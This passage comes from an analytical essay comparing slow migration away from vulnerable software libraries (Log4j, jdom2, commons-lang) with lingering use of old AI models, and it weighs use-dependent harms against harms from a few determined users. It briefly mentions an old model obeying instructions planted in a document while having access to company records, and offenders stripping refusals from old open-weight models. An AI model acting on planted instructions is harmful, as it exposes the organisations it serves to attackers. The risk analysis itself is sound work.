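These figures count downloads, not installed copies, though SC Media describes the 13 per cent as active installations. In late 2023, the security company Veracode scanned 38,278 applications that used Log4j and found Log4Shell in only 2.8 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Fifths of Log4j Apps Use Vulnerable Versions*. About another 35 per cent had a version with some other known flaw.

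Neither number measures the share of all running copies. Automated builds download the same files repeatedly, which may inflate the vulnerable share of downloads, and the three largest cloud companies account for 86 per cent of Maven Central's traffic. Veracode's customers submit their software for security checks, so they are probably more careful than most. Such a large gap between the two numbers for one well-studied library is a reason to distrust any estimate of f based only on model downloads.

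Log4Shell may also be too favourable a comparison, because few flaws get so much publicity. In the same month, December 2021, the maintainers of jdom2, a library for handling XML documents, fixed a less serious flaw by releasing version 2.0.6.1 to replace 2.0.6. In 2025, almost 58 per cent of the library's downloads were still of the vulnerable version. Most flaws in AI models will get attention closer to that given to the jdom2 flaw than to Log4Shell.

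### How long old dependencies last

Academic studies of software also find that old versions stay in use long after newer ones are released. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025) examined projects that use any of the 500 most popular Maven libraries. More than 60 per cent had at least one outdated dependency when they released their own software, even though a newer version with the same major number was available. By convention, such a version should not break anything.

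*Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) measured how long known flaws lasted in 132,235 Maven projects. The median time to a fixed release was 65 days for the library that contained the flaw, 140 days for projects that used the library directly, and 676 days for projects five steps away. Each step took a median of only about 40 days, but the delays accumulated because each project had to wait for the one before it.

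Their results also show that the formula is too simple. Three quarters of the direct users had a fix after 450 days, but if users left at a constant rate, it would have taken only 280 days, twice the median. Przymus and colleagues formally tested a constant rate and rejected it. The projects that had not yet moved were increasingly the slow ones. A permanent fraction is a crude way to represent this, because many of the slow projects do move after several years.

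Actual exposure probably lasts longer than these times. Przymus and colleagues tracked only the last affected version of each library and describe the result as a lower bound. After a project publishes a fixed release, its users still have to install it. For flaws in a project's own code, Przymus and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Iannone and colleagues in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, which covered 1,096 projects and found that at least half of the flaws survived for 511 days. Some of that time passed before anyone knew about the flaw.

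### How far the comparison applies to models

Version defaults work in much the same way for models and libraries. Maven's convention is to name one exact version, which stays in place until someone edits the file. The JavaScript registry npm favours a range of versions, so compatible updates arrive automatically. A program that loads a model by name follows the Maven pattern. Veracode's *State of Log4j Vulnerabilities* shows the consequence for libraries, reporting that 79 per cent of the time, developers never update one after adding it.

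Sonatype estimates that 5 to 15 per cent of the components in large organizations' software no longer receive any fixes. An abandoned fine-tune likewise receives none. Chains of derivative models also have delays like those Przymus and colleagues found, and these may well be longer than in ordinary software, where a library can often accept a fixed component unchanged.

Library and model updates differ most in what they change. A library patch typically alters a few lines, so a team can install it and expect the same results, whereas a new model may answer every question differently. Vikram and colleagues found that 10 per cent of the available library upgrades would have reduced known vulnerabilities and only 3 per cent would have added any. Model updates have no similarly reassuring record, and some have made refusals or code security worse.

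The closest software equivalent to changing models is probably updating the library commons-lang. Version 2.6 has a flaw that can crash a program, and the fix exists only in the 3.x series. Moving to 3.x requires developers to rewrite much of the code that calls the library. In the months after the fix came out in July 2025, 99.88 per cent of the downloads that Sonatype counted were still vulnerable, whereas Log4j's vulnerable share had fallen to 40 per cent within about a year. The commons-lang flaw is much less dangerous and had been public for only a few months, so the difficulty of updating can't explain the whole difference. But the commons-lang figure suggests that a hard update can lead to almost no migration at first.

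Companies also have better records of their libraries than of their models. A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, and security tools can compare it with public lists of flawed versions. Sonatype found that projects using a software bill of materials fixed vulnerabilities 264 days sooner on average, though well-organized teams may be more likely both to keep one and to fix flaws quickly. Sonatype also warns that these bills increasingly list what scanning tools can detect rather than what actually runs. Products seldom come with an equivalent list of models, and most of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues examined did not document their models outside the code. A hospital that learns of a flaw in an open-weight model may be unable to find out which of its suppliers use that model.

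Users have an added reason to switch models, because a new model often gives better answers too, while a corrected logging library offers little except the correction. Whether this outweighs the extra work probably depends on the user, so 13 per cent is not a forecast for models.

### Harms that fall with use and harms that need one user

Migration is most effective against harms that build up in small amounts with each use. For example, if use of a version that writes insecure code falls to 6.5 per cent of its earlier level and the remaining users are typical, that version produces 6.5 per cent as many insecure programs as before. The same applies to wrong answers, slanted accounts of politics and excessive flattery. For these harms, the few users who never leave are a much smaller problem than the many who leave late.

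Some harms depend on use but are concentrated in a few places. In 2017, attackers stole data on more than 140 million consumers from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in the library Apache Struts. According to Vikram and colleagues, a patch had been available for over two months. Even if most other organizations had updated on time, that loss would have been no smaller. An old model that obeys instructions planted in a document poses a similar risk if it has access to a company's records, because attackers can look for the systems that still use it.

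A single determined user can cause other harms. Suppose an old version gives real help with a biological weapon, and ten people a year try to use it for that, each with a 1 per cent chance of success (both numbers are invented). The yearly chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. It stays at 10 per cent even after every ordinary user has moved to a newer version, because those ten have no reason to give up the old files.

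For such a user, how long the model stays available matters most. The table compares this availability with ordinary use, again assuming a half-life of six months, 5 per cent of use that remains permanently, and a closed service that replaces the model after 30 days.

| Period | Total use, as a multiple of the closed service | Time obtainable, as a multiple of the closed service |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10 | 37 |
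| 10 years | 14 | 122 |

Moving to newer versions keeps the first multiple from growing much but has no effect on the second, which rises for as long as anyone can find a copy.

A copy of the old version eventually adds little to the danger, but only because attackers can get a more capable open-weight model by then.

Fraud and ordinary malware lie between the two extremes. They involve many offenders, so the total harm depends on how many use the old version and how much it helps each one. Offenders who want better results may move to newer models, where firm refusals would stop some of them. Those who stay with the old version, or who know how to remove the refusals, are likely to be more committed, and the usage curve for the whole population is weak evidence of how many there are.
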